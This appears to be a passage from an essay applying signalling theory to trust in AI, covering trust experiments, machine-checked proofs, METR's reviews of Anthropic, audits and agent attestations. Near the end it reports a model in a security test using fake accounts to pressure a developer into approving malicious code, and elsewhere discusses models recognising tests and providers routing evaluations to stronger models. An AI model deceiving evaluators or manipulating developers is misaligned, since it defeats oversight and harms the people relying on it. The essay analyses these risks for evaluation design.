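Lumping senders together can also help the less trustworthy ones. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues showed this in two experiments with 675 people, in which AI agents were more trustworthy than the human candidates (*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, 2025). In each round, a selector received 10 points, asked two candidates the same question, and read their replies. The selector then either kept the points or gave them to one candidate. The experimenters tripled any points given, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were people and half were agents running on GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the experimenters did not tell participants about the agents.

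The agents returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4. The agents were also easy to spot, because their replies averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people's. But when selectors invested, they chose agents only 47% of the time. A selector who always took the longer reply would have picked an agent in 95% of the rounds that offered one, according to *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), a longer account that adds a third experiment.

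The selectors' expectations explain their choices. They expected 13.7 points from agents and 12.8 from people, almost as if all candidates belonged to one group, which undervalued the agents by more than 5 points. By the last round, selectors expected 13.7 points from people who returned 9.7. They seem to have credited the agents' generosity to everyone, including the people taking advantage of it. In groups without agents, selectors' expectations were about right.

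Pooling holds down the pay of able workers in Spence's market in much the same way, but here the signal had not been diluted. Length distinguished the two groups well, but selectors hadn't learned to use it. These selectors still earned more than those in all-human groups because about half of their investments went to generous agents, but they could have earned even more.

### Do labels help?

In the second experiment, some groups saw an icon marking each candidate as a person or an AI. The labels hurt the agents at first. In the first two rounds, selectors who invested chose people 59% of the time, although they expected at least as much from the agents. In the last five rounds, they chose people only 42% of the time, and by the end they expected 18.2 points from agents and 13.4 from people. The labels let selectors connect each result with the right kind of candidate, and reduced their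 average shortfall against the best available choice from 3.9 to 2.7 points a round.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer agents may behave differently. Jiang and colleagues gave five other language models the same instructions. All of them wrote longer replies than people did, and all but a small Mistral model returned more points. None of the models was told to exploit selectors, but a company could easily tell them to.

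The labels probably helped because they marked a real difference that selectors could profit from noticing. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used labels that marked no real difference. Groups of three bargained over 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split. All 2,234 participants were people, but each saw the others labelled as human or AI. In groups with mixed labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. They joined slightly fewer deals and got less from the deals they joined.

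The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners, although players had many chances to notice that the "AI" players were behaving like everyone else. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person also made little difference. Bargaining is an imperfect measure of trust, since a low offer may reflect a guess that an AI will settle for less. Still, the result suggests that a label can keep putting people at a disadvantage even when it doesn't predict their behavior.

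### Losses can come before distrust

Because people adjust slowly, they may keep trusting a display after it has stopped being a good guide. As the number of bad systems in the market rose from three to six, delegation fell only from 60% of decisions to 48%, which a company tracking usage would have seen as a modest decline. But delegating a decision to a random system went from earning 3.75 coins more than answering alone to earning 3 fewer. With nine bad systems, it earned 9.75 fewer. Someone who delegates a third of their decisions at that loss earns about a fifth less than they would by ignoring AI.

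There is less evidence on timing, because each group in that experiment faced a fixed share of bad systems and nobody saw the market get worse. The closest evidence comes from the third experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which lasted 18 rounds. Selectors without labels misjudged the candidates early on, and later kept their points more often instead of investing them. Those whose expectations were furthest off kept their points most often. This distrust was mild, since selectors without labels kept their points in only about 9% of the later rounds.

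Slow distrust also encourages imitation. In the trust game with 75% of systems trustworthy, trustors settled at relying on the display 30% of the time, and imitators earned nothing. If trustors instead keep relying on it 60% of the time, an imitator earns 0.3, so every untrustworthy system has a reason to imitate. If they all do, a system showing the display is trustworthy with probability 75% instead of 80%, and trustors lose 0.25 on average each time they rely on it. The theory's limit on imitation therefore depends on trustors noticing when imitation exceeds it.

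Honest developers lose out when people trust good systems too little. Suppose being trusted by everyone is worth 1 to a developer, and proving that its system is reliable costs 0.7. If only 58% of those who see the proof rely on the system, as in the group that could identify the good system with certainty, the developer loses 0.12 by providing the proof.

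## How do trustors move to costlier signals, and what does the move cost?

A developer has even less reason to pay for proof while people still trust the signal that every system displays. In the trust game with 90% of systems trustworthy, a trustworthy system would gain no extra trust from a better signal, so it would switch only if the new signal cost less than the 0.1 it already pays.

Trustors have a reason to move to costlier signals, because a perfect test would spare them the average loss of (1 − p)L from relying on every system. If L = 4 and 90% of systems are trustworthy, that loss is 0.4 per system, so trustors should be willing to pay up to 0.4 per system for the test. Economists call this screening because the side that lacks the information sets the test.

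Below the trust threshold, trustors without a test would decline every system, so a perfect test is worth pG, the gain from the trustworthy systems it lets them use. Its value is therefore highest, at 0.8, when 80% of systems are trustworthy, and is only 0.04 when 99% are. Errors reduce a test's value. When 90% of systems are trustworthy, a test that catches four in five untrustworthy systems but fails one in ten trustworthy ones is worth 0.32 − 0.09 = 0.23.

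A good test may also cost far more than any one user stands to gain. If testing a system costs 300, no single user will do it to save 0.4, although a thousand users would together save 400. Either someone tests on behalf of many users, or the sender pays for the test once and shows everyone the result.

### When trustworthy senders move too

Senders have a reason to switch signals once trust has fallen. When 75% of systems are trustworthy, a trustworthy system nets only 0.2 and an imitator nets nothing. A new signal that won everyone's trust would bring in 1, so a trustworthy system would replace the old signal with one that cost it up to 0.8. Because an imitator nets nothing from the old signal, it would copy the new one unless copying cost more than 1.

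The new signal must cost imitators more than the old one did, but it need not cost honest senders more, as with the warranty on a sound car. A signal that cost both types 0.9 would be worse than useless, because trustworthy systems would net only 0.1 from it and stay with the old display, while imitators would gain 0.1 by sending it.

Trustors also have to interpret the new signal correctly without any experience of it. Kreps and Sobel describe a rule for such cases, the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987. If a type of sender would earn less by sending the new signal than it does now, however favourably trustors interpreted it, trustors should conclude that the signal did not come from that type. The present outcome fails the test if, once those types are ruled out, a remaining type would be sure to gain by sending the signal.

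An imitator now earns 0. If the new signal costs it 1.2, it would lose 0.2 by sending the signal even if every trustor believed it. A trustor who sees the signal should therefore conclude that the sender is trustworthy and rely on it. If the signal costs a trustworthy system 0.5, that system nets 0.5 by sending it instead of 0.2, so it will send it and the old outcome fails. If 90% of systems are trustworthy, the old outcome survives the same reasoning, because a trustworthy system gains only if the new signal costs it less than 0.1. If a new badge is free, the criterion gives a trustor no grounds for ruling out imitators, because they could gain from the badge as easily as anyone.

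The table shows how the move affects each side, assuming that the new signal is too costly for imitators to send. The last column sums the average gains of trustors and senders, counting imitators as senders.

| Trustworthy share | What trustors go by | Trustor's average result | Each trustworthy system nets | Each untrustworthy system nets | Total per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Old display | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
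| 75% | New signal costing honest senders 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 75% | New signal costing honest senders 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 90% | Old display | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| 90% | New signal costing honest senders 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.62 |
| 90% | New signal costing honest senders 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.08 |

At 75%, even the costlier signal is a large improvement. At 90%, trustors who insisted on it would gain 0.4 each, but every trustworthy system would lose 0.7, and the total would fall. The total breaks even when the signal costs trustworthy systems about 0.47. Trustors don't pay for the signal, so they can insist on one that costs more than that. Trustworthy systems would still comply, since a payoff of 0.2 is better than having no users.

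### A few bad senders can be enough

In Spence's job market, pooling is more fragile, because the wage rises with every increase in the probability that a worker is able. If 99% of the workers in Rasmusen's example are able and nobody buys education, everyone earns 5.465, which is only 0.035 less than a worker known to be able would earn. A hundredth of a unit of education would cost an able worker about 0.015 and a low-ability worker 0.04, so only an able worker could gain by buying it. By the intuitive criterion, employers should take anyone who buys it to be able and pay 5.5, so the pooling outcome fails.

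But the able workers can't stop at a hundredth of a unit. Once they all buy it, employers assume that anyone without it has low ability and pay them 2. A low-ability worker would then gain by spending 0.04 to earn 5.5. Able workers therefore have to keep buying more until they reach 7/8 of a unit, where low-ability workers no longer gain by imitating them. Able workers then net 4.23 and low-ability workers 2, whereas both had 5.465 before.

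In the theory, one bad car in a hundred forces the owners of the other ninety-nine to offer long warranties, and each owner's burden doesn't shrink as bad cars become rarer. Kreps and Sobel think this may be the theory's least appealing feature. They also report the objection that the criterion compares every deviation with what senders earn in an outcome that the deviation would destroy. The low-ability worker who wouldn't spend 0.04 while the pool lasted would spend it once the pool was gone. In 1993, Mailath and others proposed that employers instead treat an unexpected signal as an attempt by some senders to move to another outcome they prefer. The pool in this example would then survive, because able workers do better in it than at 7/8 of a unit.

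Competition among trustors can also undo the move to costlier signals. With the same workers, an employer could offer everyone 5.4 and require no education. Every worker would accept, and the employer would make 0.065 on each. But a rival could then lure away the able workers by offering slightly more to those with a little schooling. Kreps and Sobel note that, for this reason, there is often no settled set of contracts when employers make the offers. Buyers of AI systems could have the same problem. If bad vendors are rare, a hospital that demands an expensive test may lose good vendors to hospitals that don't.

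### Looking harder at the old signal

Trustors can also examine the signal they already have more closely. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used this idea to explain why people might benefit from having a conscience. A blush can give away a lie, but other people will trust someone they know blushes when lying. 鵜野 (2021) works through the model with numbers in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese-language review of Frank's paper.

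Two strangers can start a venture that depends on trust, or choose a safe arrangement that pays them 2 each. In the venture, two honest partners get 3 each and two dishonest ones get 2 each. If only one is honest, the cheat gets 4 and the honest partner gets 1. Compared with the safe arrangement, an honest person gains 1 by trusting another honest person and loses 1 by trusting a cheat, so the trust threshold is a 50% chance that the partner is honest.

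Tone of voice and expression, which people can't fully control, add up to a score. Honest people score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, and dishonest people score between 0 and 4, with an average of 2. Anyone who scores above 4 must be honest and anyone who scores below 1 must be dishonest, but a score in between could belong to either. Reading a stranger's cues costs 0.25.

Let h be the share of honest people. An honest person who trusts a randomly chosen partner gets 3h + (1 − h), or 1 + 2h, on average. Someone who reads cues can get at most 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. Reading cues is therefore a waste when 1 + 2h exceeds 2.75, or when more than 87.5% of people are honest. In such a population nobody reads cues, and a cheat always earns 1 more than an honest person would with the same partner. In Frank's model the type that earns more multiplies, so the share of honest people falls.

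Honesty spreads when almost everyone is a cheat, because the few honest people who score above 4 use resources to find one another and earn 2.75, while everyone else earns 2. By 鵜野's approximate calculations, the population reaches a balance when somewhere between 48% and 63% of people are honest. Some cheats always survive when reading cues takes resources and the cues are imperfect. Without those two limits, honest people would drive out the cheats completely.

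Philosophers have criticised Frank's account of why a rational person would keep a promise. According to *Emotions as strategic signals*, his account depends on David Gauthier's theory of rational choice, which has not stood up to criticism. The balance between checking and cheating doesn't depend on that theory, though.

Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, derives a similar balance without appealing to conscience. The imitators in this model include minors who buy alcohol with fake driving licences and people who try to escape a genocide by passing as members of another group. Fearon compares them to poker players who bluff, because the gain from bluffing depends on how often the others call.

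Let d be the cost of a check and s the chance that it catches an imitator, and suppose that it never fails an honest sender. If a share q of the senders showing a display are imitators, a check saves the trustor qsL on average. It is worth making when qsL is more than d. Below that point trustors stop checking and imitation grows, and above it they check everyone and imitation shrinks, so the share of imitators settles at

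q = d / (sL).

If a check costs 0.2 and catches half of all imitators, and relying on an imitator loses 4, the check breaks even when the share of imitators among those checked is q = 0.2/(0.5 × 4) = 10%.

The formula does not include what imitators gain. Suppose that imitating costs 0.3, success brings 1 and getting caught costs 3. Trustors then have to check 35% of displays to hold the share of imitators at 10%. If success becomes worth 2, they have to check 68%, but the share of imitators stays at 10%. That share falls to 5% if the trustor's loss doubles. Fearon suggests that this might help explain why attempts to pass as someone else seem to be surprisingly rare during genocides, when the stakes for both sides are extremely high.

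The result does not hold in two cases. If there are too few potential imitators to make up 10% of the senders showing the display, nobody checks and all of them get through. If checks are weak and the rewards are large, imitation can be worthwhile even when trustors check everyone, and the imitators' share rises above 10%. As the stakes rise for both sides, imitation can therefore increase, then decrease, then increase again.

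Trustors can do well by checking the existing signal instead of moving to a new one. When 75% of systems are trustworthy, trustors who can make the checks just described gain 0.5 on average from each display instead of nothing, and a trustworthy system nets 0.9 because trustors always end up relying on it. But at stakes of four to one, trustors stop relying on a display once imitators exceed 20%, and at that share a check that costs 0.2 is worthwhile only if it catches at least a quarter of them. If AI lowers the detection rate below that, trustors no longer gain from checking the old signal.

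### Adding evidence that AI can't produce

Vaccari analyses what happens when senders can combine the old signal with a harder one. An applicant can submit an artefact that AI can help produce, such as a written application, and also give hard evidence that AI can't help with, such as a supervised work trial. Employers can assess only a limited amount of hard evidence from each applicant. Vaccari assumes that strong applicants have a larger cost advantage over weak ones in the trial than in the writing.

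Let the gain from being recognised as strong be 1. To stand out, a strong applicant has to submit something that would cost a weak one at least 1 to match. The trial is the least costly way to do this, so strong applicants use as much of it as they can and make up the rest in writing. If the longest trial on offer would cost a weak applicant 0.45, matching the writing must cost them at least another 0.55. If each unit of written quality costs a weak applicant 1.2, a strong one has to produce 0.55/1.2, or about 0.46 units.

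In one of Vaccari's examples, two companies sell AI writing tools, and one of them finds it profitable to improve its tool for both weak and strong applicants. A weak applicant can now match each unit of quality for about 1.03 instead of 1.2, so a strong applicant has to produce 0.53 units. Although each unit takes less work with the improved tool, the total effort and computing that go into applications rise by about 3%, and the company has also spent money on the improvement. The employer learns nothing new, because it could already identify every strong applicant. Signalling still uses fewer resources than it would without AI, but society would have been better off with the older tools.

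A longer trial would cut this waste, because each increase in capacity replaces some writing. A trial that cost a weak applicant the full 1 would make the AI-assisted writing unnecessary.

Employers should not always pay for enough trials to tell everyone apart. In Vaccari's model, the quality of an application has no use beyond what it reveals, so society has to weigh the effort that goes into signals against the harm from misjudging people. If 95% of applicants are strong, an employer who treats them all alike misjudges 5% badly and the rest only slightly, and the effort of sorting them may outweigh the harm from those mistakes. Vaccari constructs a case in which an employer pays for more trials and gets the accuracy it wanted, but leaves society worse off. Without the extra trials, strong and weak applicants sent similar applications at little expense. With them, applicants and the AI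 company spend more. The employer ignores that spending because it falls on others. Trustors in the trust game could similarly insist on a signal that is too costly for honest senders.

More verification can leave an employer knowing less. Suppose again that 95% of applicants are strong and that a single company sells the AI tool. Without trials, strong applicants need a lot of writing to stand out, so the company earns most by selling to them, and the employer can tell who is strong from the applications. Now suppose a regulator requires employers to offer trials that supply 0.9 of the required deterrence of 1. Strong applicants then need little additional writing and would buy little AI, so the company earns more by improving the tool for weak applicants and setting its prices so that they can match the strong ones' applications. Because most applicants are strong, an average applicant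 already looks good, and being recognised as strong is worth only 0.05 more, which is less than a strong applicant would have to spend to stand out. Everyone sends the same application, and the employer can't tell who is strong.

An employer who foresaw this would not have paid for the extra trials, so the example needs a regulator as well as a seller with the power to set prices. Vaccari shows that if several companies sell the same tool, they can end up charging only what the computing costs, and strong applicants then always stand out. The paper proves that such cases can occur but has no data on whether they do.

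When more trials help, the response of the company selling the tool can undo part of the gain. In a version where the company can profit only from weak applicants, some of them imitate strong ones and the rest don't try. When trials supply 0.64 of the deterrence, an applicant who sends the shared application has an 80% chance of being strong. If the tool and its price stayed the same, raising the 0.64 to 0.81 would deter enough weak applicants to increase that chance to 97%. But the company would lose customers, so it changes its offer in a way that makes the shared application less demanding, and the chance rises only to 90%.

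### Newcomers, and senders who can afford to keep quiet

Unlike a work trial, which anyone can take, a track record is available only to established senders. When employers on Freelancer.com began relying on reputation scores instead of proposals, capable newcomers lost their best way to compete. A rough calculation shows how much a newcomer might have to pay to get started.

Suppose that 60% of new AI systems are trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy one shows a fault in half of its jobs. A trustor who gains 1 by relying on a trustworthy system and loses 4 by relying on an untrustworthy one would lose 1 on average with a new system (0.4 × 4 − 0.6), so its developer would have to offer a discount of 1 to win the first job. After one job without a fault, the probability that the system is trustworthy rises to 75%, and the discount drops to 0.25. After two, the probability is 86%, above the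 80% at which the trustor breaks even, and the developer can charge the full price.

The requirement filters well, since three quarters of untrustworthy newcomers will have shown a fault by then. But the developer of a trustworthy newcomer has to pay 1.25 that an established rival of the same quality doesn't. That expense may keep a poor developer out of the market, though a rich one will hardly notice it. When a good system is kept out, trustors lose the use of it and probably never learn that it existed.

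The best senders may stop using the common signal altogether, which Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call countersignalling in *Too cool for school?*. In their example, workers' output is worth 400, 700 or 900, and there are as many workers at the bottom as at the top. Middling and top workers had good school grades because the standards were low. Applicants can mention good grades at an interview, but a weak applicant who lied about them would risk being caught. The interviewer also hears from a former boss, who praises top workers, criticises weak ones and is equally likely to do either for middling ones.

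Suppose the interviewer believes that only middling workers mention their grades. A middling worker who mentions them earns 700. Keeping quiet would earn 900 after a good reference and 400 after a bad one, or 650 on average, so the worker does better by mentioning them. A top worker can count on a good reference, and so earns 900 by keeping quiet but would earn only 700 by mentioning grades. Weak workers also keep quiet, as long as lying would cost them at least 300. Everyone's behaviour then confirms the interviewer's belief, and the interviewer can use the reference to tell the top workers from the weak ones.

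Even if the reference is wrong about a quarter of top and weak workers, a top worker who stays silent still earns 712.5 on average, slightly more than the 700 for mentioning grades. Without any reference, top workers would have to mention their grades like the middling ones. Feltovich and colleagues tested both versions of the game in an experiment. Players began almost the same way in each, but by the end many top types kept quiet when there was extra information, and almost none did when there wasn't.

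Strong senders have more reason to withhold a signal when it is easy to send. Good grades reveal little about a worker when middling workers can get them easily, so top workers can stand out by not mentioning theirs. If grading became strict enough that middling workers gave up on good grades, silence would no longer set top workers apart, and they would start mentioning their grades again. If AI makes a display easy for every middling sender, the strongest senders could likewise stop using it.

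A well-known developer could therefore skip a safety seal that its middling rivals all display, without being careless. Its users know from long experience how its systems behave, and that experience serves as the reference. A trustor who marked down every system without a seal would reject some of the best systems along with the worst. A newcomer has no such reference, so however good its system is, it has to show the seal, and trustors will then take the system for a middling one.

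## Which new signals are trustors of AI turning to?

A newcomer without a track record does best with evidence that a stranger can check alone. Such evidence is now plentiful for claims that can be formally proved, because AI systems have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs. To prove in Lean that two even numbers add up to an even number, an author first has to define "even" exactly, as a number n that equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof starts with two even numbers, k + k and m + m, and has to supply a whole number that, added to itself, gives their total. The author offers k + m, and Lean checks that (k + m) + (k + m) equals the total. If the author offered k + 2m instead, Lean would reject the proof. Authors usually write in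 shorthand, which Lean expands into elementary steps. A small core program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects each step.

The proof-checking kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so fluency and reputation make no difference. An imitator here is a sender whose claim is false, and unless the kernel has a bug, no amount of money or skill will make the kernel accept it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about sixteen years to read at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day. The people who maintain Lean and its main library certified it the next day,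 after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A mathematician still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it to be sure that Lean has checked the theorem Riemann had in mind, but this takes little time.

Once an author finds a proof, anyone with a computer can check it. AI has made proofs much easier to find, which helps only senders whose claims are true. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, easier writing ruined the tailored proposal as a signal because it helped weak applicants at least as much as strong ones.

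In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so people have to check the other 400 or so by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error. But the code is evidence about individual papers and only weak evidence about the model. A model that was right one time in ten could attach code to its correct papers and leave readers to judge the rest.

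Proofs can also cover software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel had taken 20 person-years. In some cases Claude had to patch a bug before it could prove the property, so no one could have proved that property for a library with the bug.

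Each proof covers only the property in its written statement. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a program might still return wrong answers or crash on a longer input. Dilution is therefore more likely to come from weak statements than from faulty proofs. If vendors start advertising software as "formally verified" and the badge requires only that some property has been proved, a careless vendor can prove something trivial, perhaps that the program starts without crashing. Careful and careless vendors will then show the same badge, backed by valid proofs. The risk grows if the AI system that writes the proof also chooses what to prove. Trustors can protect themselves by reading what was proved, but a patient or a small firm is unlikely to do that.

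Most of what people want to know about an AI system has no formal statement. Nobody knows how to state in Lean that an assistant will give patients good advice or that it won't deceive its developer.

### Outside reviewers

For questions like these, trustors have begun turning to outsiders with access to information the public doesn't have. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do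 such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training.

They were much more critical of the methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

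The doubt about detection is that b, the rate at which untrustworthy senders show the display, may be high. Suppose a method gives the verdict "low risk" to 95% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones. The verdict then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 1.36. One known reason for a high b is that models may recognise tests. METR (2026) raised this in March about an earlier report, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among its limitations.

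The reviewers were persuaded by evidence of limited capability. This evidence is sounder, because a model that cannot do much harm is fairly safe whatever its aims, but it doesn't show that a more capable successor with the same aims would be safe.

An untrustworthy firm can make a pledge more easily than it can get a favorable review, provided the reviewer sometimes disagrees, as METR has with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August version. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

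Reviewers can also expose a statement that is true but tells readers too little. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

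The firm under review still controls much of what the public sees. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk team, including company hardware and desks, and no longer has a veto over their risk analysis. But this deeper access also brought more secrecy. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

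Readers of that assessment can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR, and some people don't. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

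METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the simplest version of this charge, that a friendly reviewer approves everything. Social ties could still affect how hard a reviewer looks, which is less visible. Those ties matter a great deal if most of the evidence is redacted, but hardly at all if it is public, because a hostile expert can then redo the analysis.

### What happens when every firm has an auditor?

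Reviews like METR's could soon be the norm. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

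Unlike the Paris Call, the accord calls for something that outsiders can easily confirm. But if all six firms meet the deadline, a hospital won't be able to judge which of them is more careful by whether they have an auditor. It will learn more from details such as what the auditor was allowed to see, what it published and whether the firm changed anything as a result.

The timing will make auditing harder at first, because the firms are to hire auditors in December but the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The deeper problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that auditing itself is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised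 claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Financial auditors, by contrast, compare a company's books with existing rules. Until AI auditors have similar rules, two competent ones could reach opposite verdicts on the same firm.

Who picks the auditor therefore matters more. In the earlier example, 60% of senders are trustworthy, and 90% of trustworthy senders and 20% of untrustworthy ones could get the outside tester's report. If senders can approach several auditors in private and announce only a favourable verdict, and the verdicts are independent, the report quickly becomes weaker evidence as they approach more auditors.

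| Auditors a firm can try | Careful firms that end up with a good report | Careless firms that end up with a good report | Chance that a firm with a good report is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 80% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 49% | 75% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 69% |

By the third auditor, a trustor with a threshold of 80% can't use the report, even though no auditor has become less strict. In practice some auditors might become less strict, since firms that can choose tend to pick lenient ones. Requiring firms to name every auditor they have approached would undo most of the damage shown in the table, because it would reveal a careless firm's failed attempts. Having a regulator assign the auditors would go further, and would also stop auditors from competing on leniency.

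No one has reported plans for either rule, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is weighing whether to make the accord binding. Universal audits that don't rank firms could still improve firms' behavior, just as a shared pledge can. But more verification doesn't guarantee more information, as Vaccari's example of compulsory work trials showed.

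### Records, attestations and bonds for AI agents

An AI agent that needs a contract clause summarised in the next ten seconds can't commission a review. For such cases, Mittal proposes a "trust layer" on top of the protocols that agents already use. Instead of just listing its skills, an agent would publish its accuracy on a task, such as 91% on a named benchmark, along with where that accuracy falls off, which version of its model was tested and when the claim expires. Because anyone can inflate a number, the listing would also point to the evaluation behind it.

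A caller could also test an agent by sending it tasks to which the caller already knows the answers. Mittal's simulated agents are right either 92% or 55% of the time. Of the better ones, 78% would get three such tasks right, compared with 17% of the others. If 60% of agents are of the better kind, an agent that passes all three has an 88% chance of being one of them. However, the caller would turn away more than a fifth of the good agents and pay for three tasks it didn't need. A dishonest provider could also send anything that looks like a test to a stronger model and everything else to a cheap one.

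Testing every new agent is wasteful if thousands of callers do it separately, so Mittal adds attestation, in which an independent party tests the agent once and signs the result. Let g be what an agent gains from being taken for reliable, cH what a reliable agent pays to earn the credential, and c the extra that an unreliable one would have to pay. The credential separates the two if

cH ≤ g and cH + c > g,

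which is the trust game's condition with the imitator's cost split into two parts. Mittal goes on to ask whether a provider would pay to become reliable in the first place. It would if the improvement cost no more than g − cH, so an expensive credential discourages honest providers from improving, even while it keeps the dishonest ones out. In the simulation, with c set at one and a half times g, 58% of providers chose to be reliable, whereas almost none did without the layer. Nobody has yet measured the design on a live network.

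A caller who doesn't know whether to trust an agent may not know whether to trust its attester either. Mittal's main answer is that the attester should publish the test and a full record of the run, so that anyone can repeat it. Callers then rely less on the attester's judgment, and someone will eventually catch an attester that invents results. Callers who trust no attester can still test agents themselves. Callers can also compare an attester's ratings with how the agents perform, and ignore an attester that keeps overrating them.

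These answers work well for tasks that anyone can rerun, but Mittal concedes that they are weaker elsewhere. An attester that colludes with a provider can profit until callers have seen enough failures. An attester can also mislead callers by choosing tests that flatter the provider, even if it publishes every run honestly. Developers can train their models on a public test, but if the test is private, outsiders can't rerun it and callers have to take the attester's word.

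Agents or attesters could also post a bond, which is money they lose when they are wrong. Suppose being thought reliable is worth 1 per job and callers confirm half of all wrong answers. An agent that is right 92% of the time would then forfeit its bond on 4% of jobs, and one that is right 55% of the time on 22.5%. A bond of about 4.4 would make it unprofitable for the weaker agent to pose as reliable, and would cost the better agent 0.18 per job on average. If callers confirm only one wrong answer in ten, the bond has to be about 22. The better agent still loses 0.18 per job on average, but it has to set aside five times as much money for each job, which a small developer may not have.

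Records also depend on somebody noticing when an agent falls short. Mittal estimates the future income that an agent risks by overclaiming at roughly δpg/(1 − δ), where p is the chance of discovery in each period, g is the gain from overclaiming in one period, and δ is the value of the next period's income relative to this one's. With δ at 0.9 this is 9pg, which is more than the gain if callers discover overclaiming more than one time in nine. If they rarely do, even a long clean record is poor evidence. When callers notice one wrong answer in ten, 85% of the better agents and 40% of the weaker ones will get through twenty jobs without a complaint. If an agent had a 60% chance of being one of the better ones beforehand, that record raises the chance only to 76%. A provider could launch a thousand weak agents, drop the 600 that drew complaints and offer the rest for hire with clean records.

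A provider doesn't need luck to get good reviews if it can forge them as cheaply as on the blockchain registries that Xiong and colleagues studied. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Mittal proposes weighting each endorsement by the standing of the agent that gives it, so a thousand fake agents endorsing one another would add little unless a trusted agent endorsed one of them. This design reduces the problem of fake identities and collusion but doesn't solve it, and it favours agents that arrived early.

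### Why some signals last longer than others

A signal tends to last if progress in AI makes it easier for honest senders to produce but not for imitators. Machine-checked proof is the clearest case, since a better model can prove more true statements but still can't prove false ones. Evidence that a model isn't capable of causing harm is the least durable, because every improvement in the model undermines it. Reviews fall in between, because better AI tools help auditors examine more of a model's conduct, but a better model is also more likely to detect when it is being audited.

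It also helps if the signal is itself what the trustor wants. A tailored proposal was only a by-product of a freelancer's care, and AI could write one without that care. A correct answer to a task from the caller's own files is already part of the work. An agent trained to pass many such tests would have learned to do the job, unless it can tell the tests from real work.

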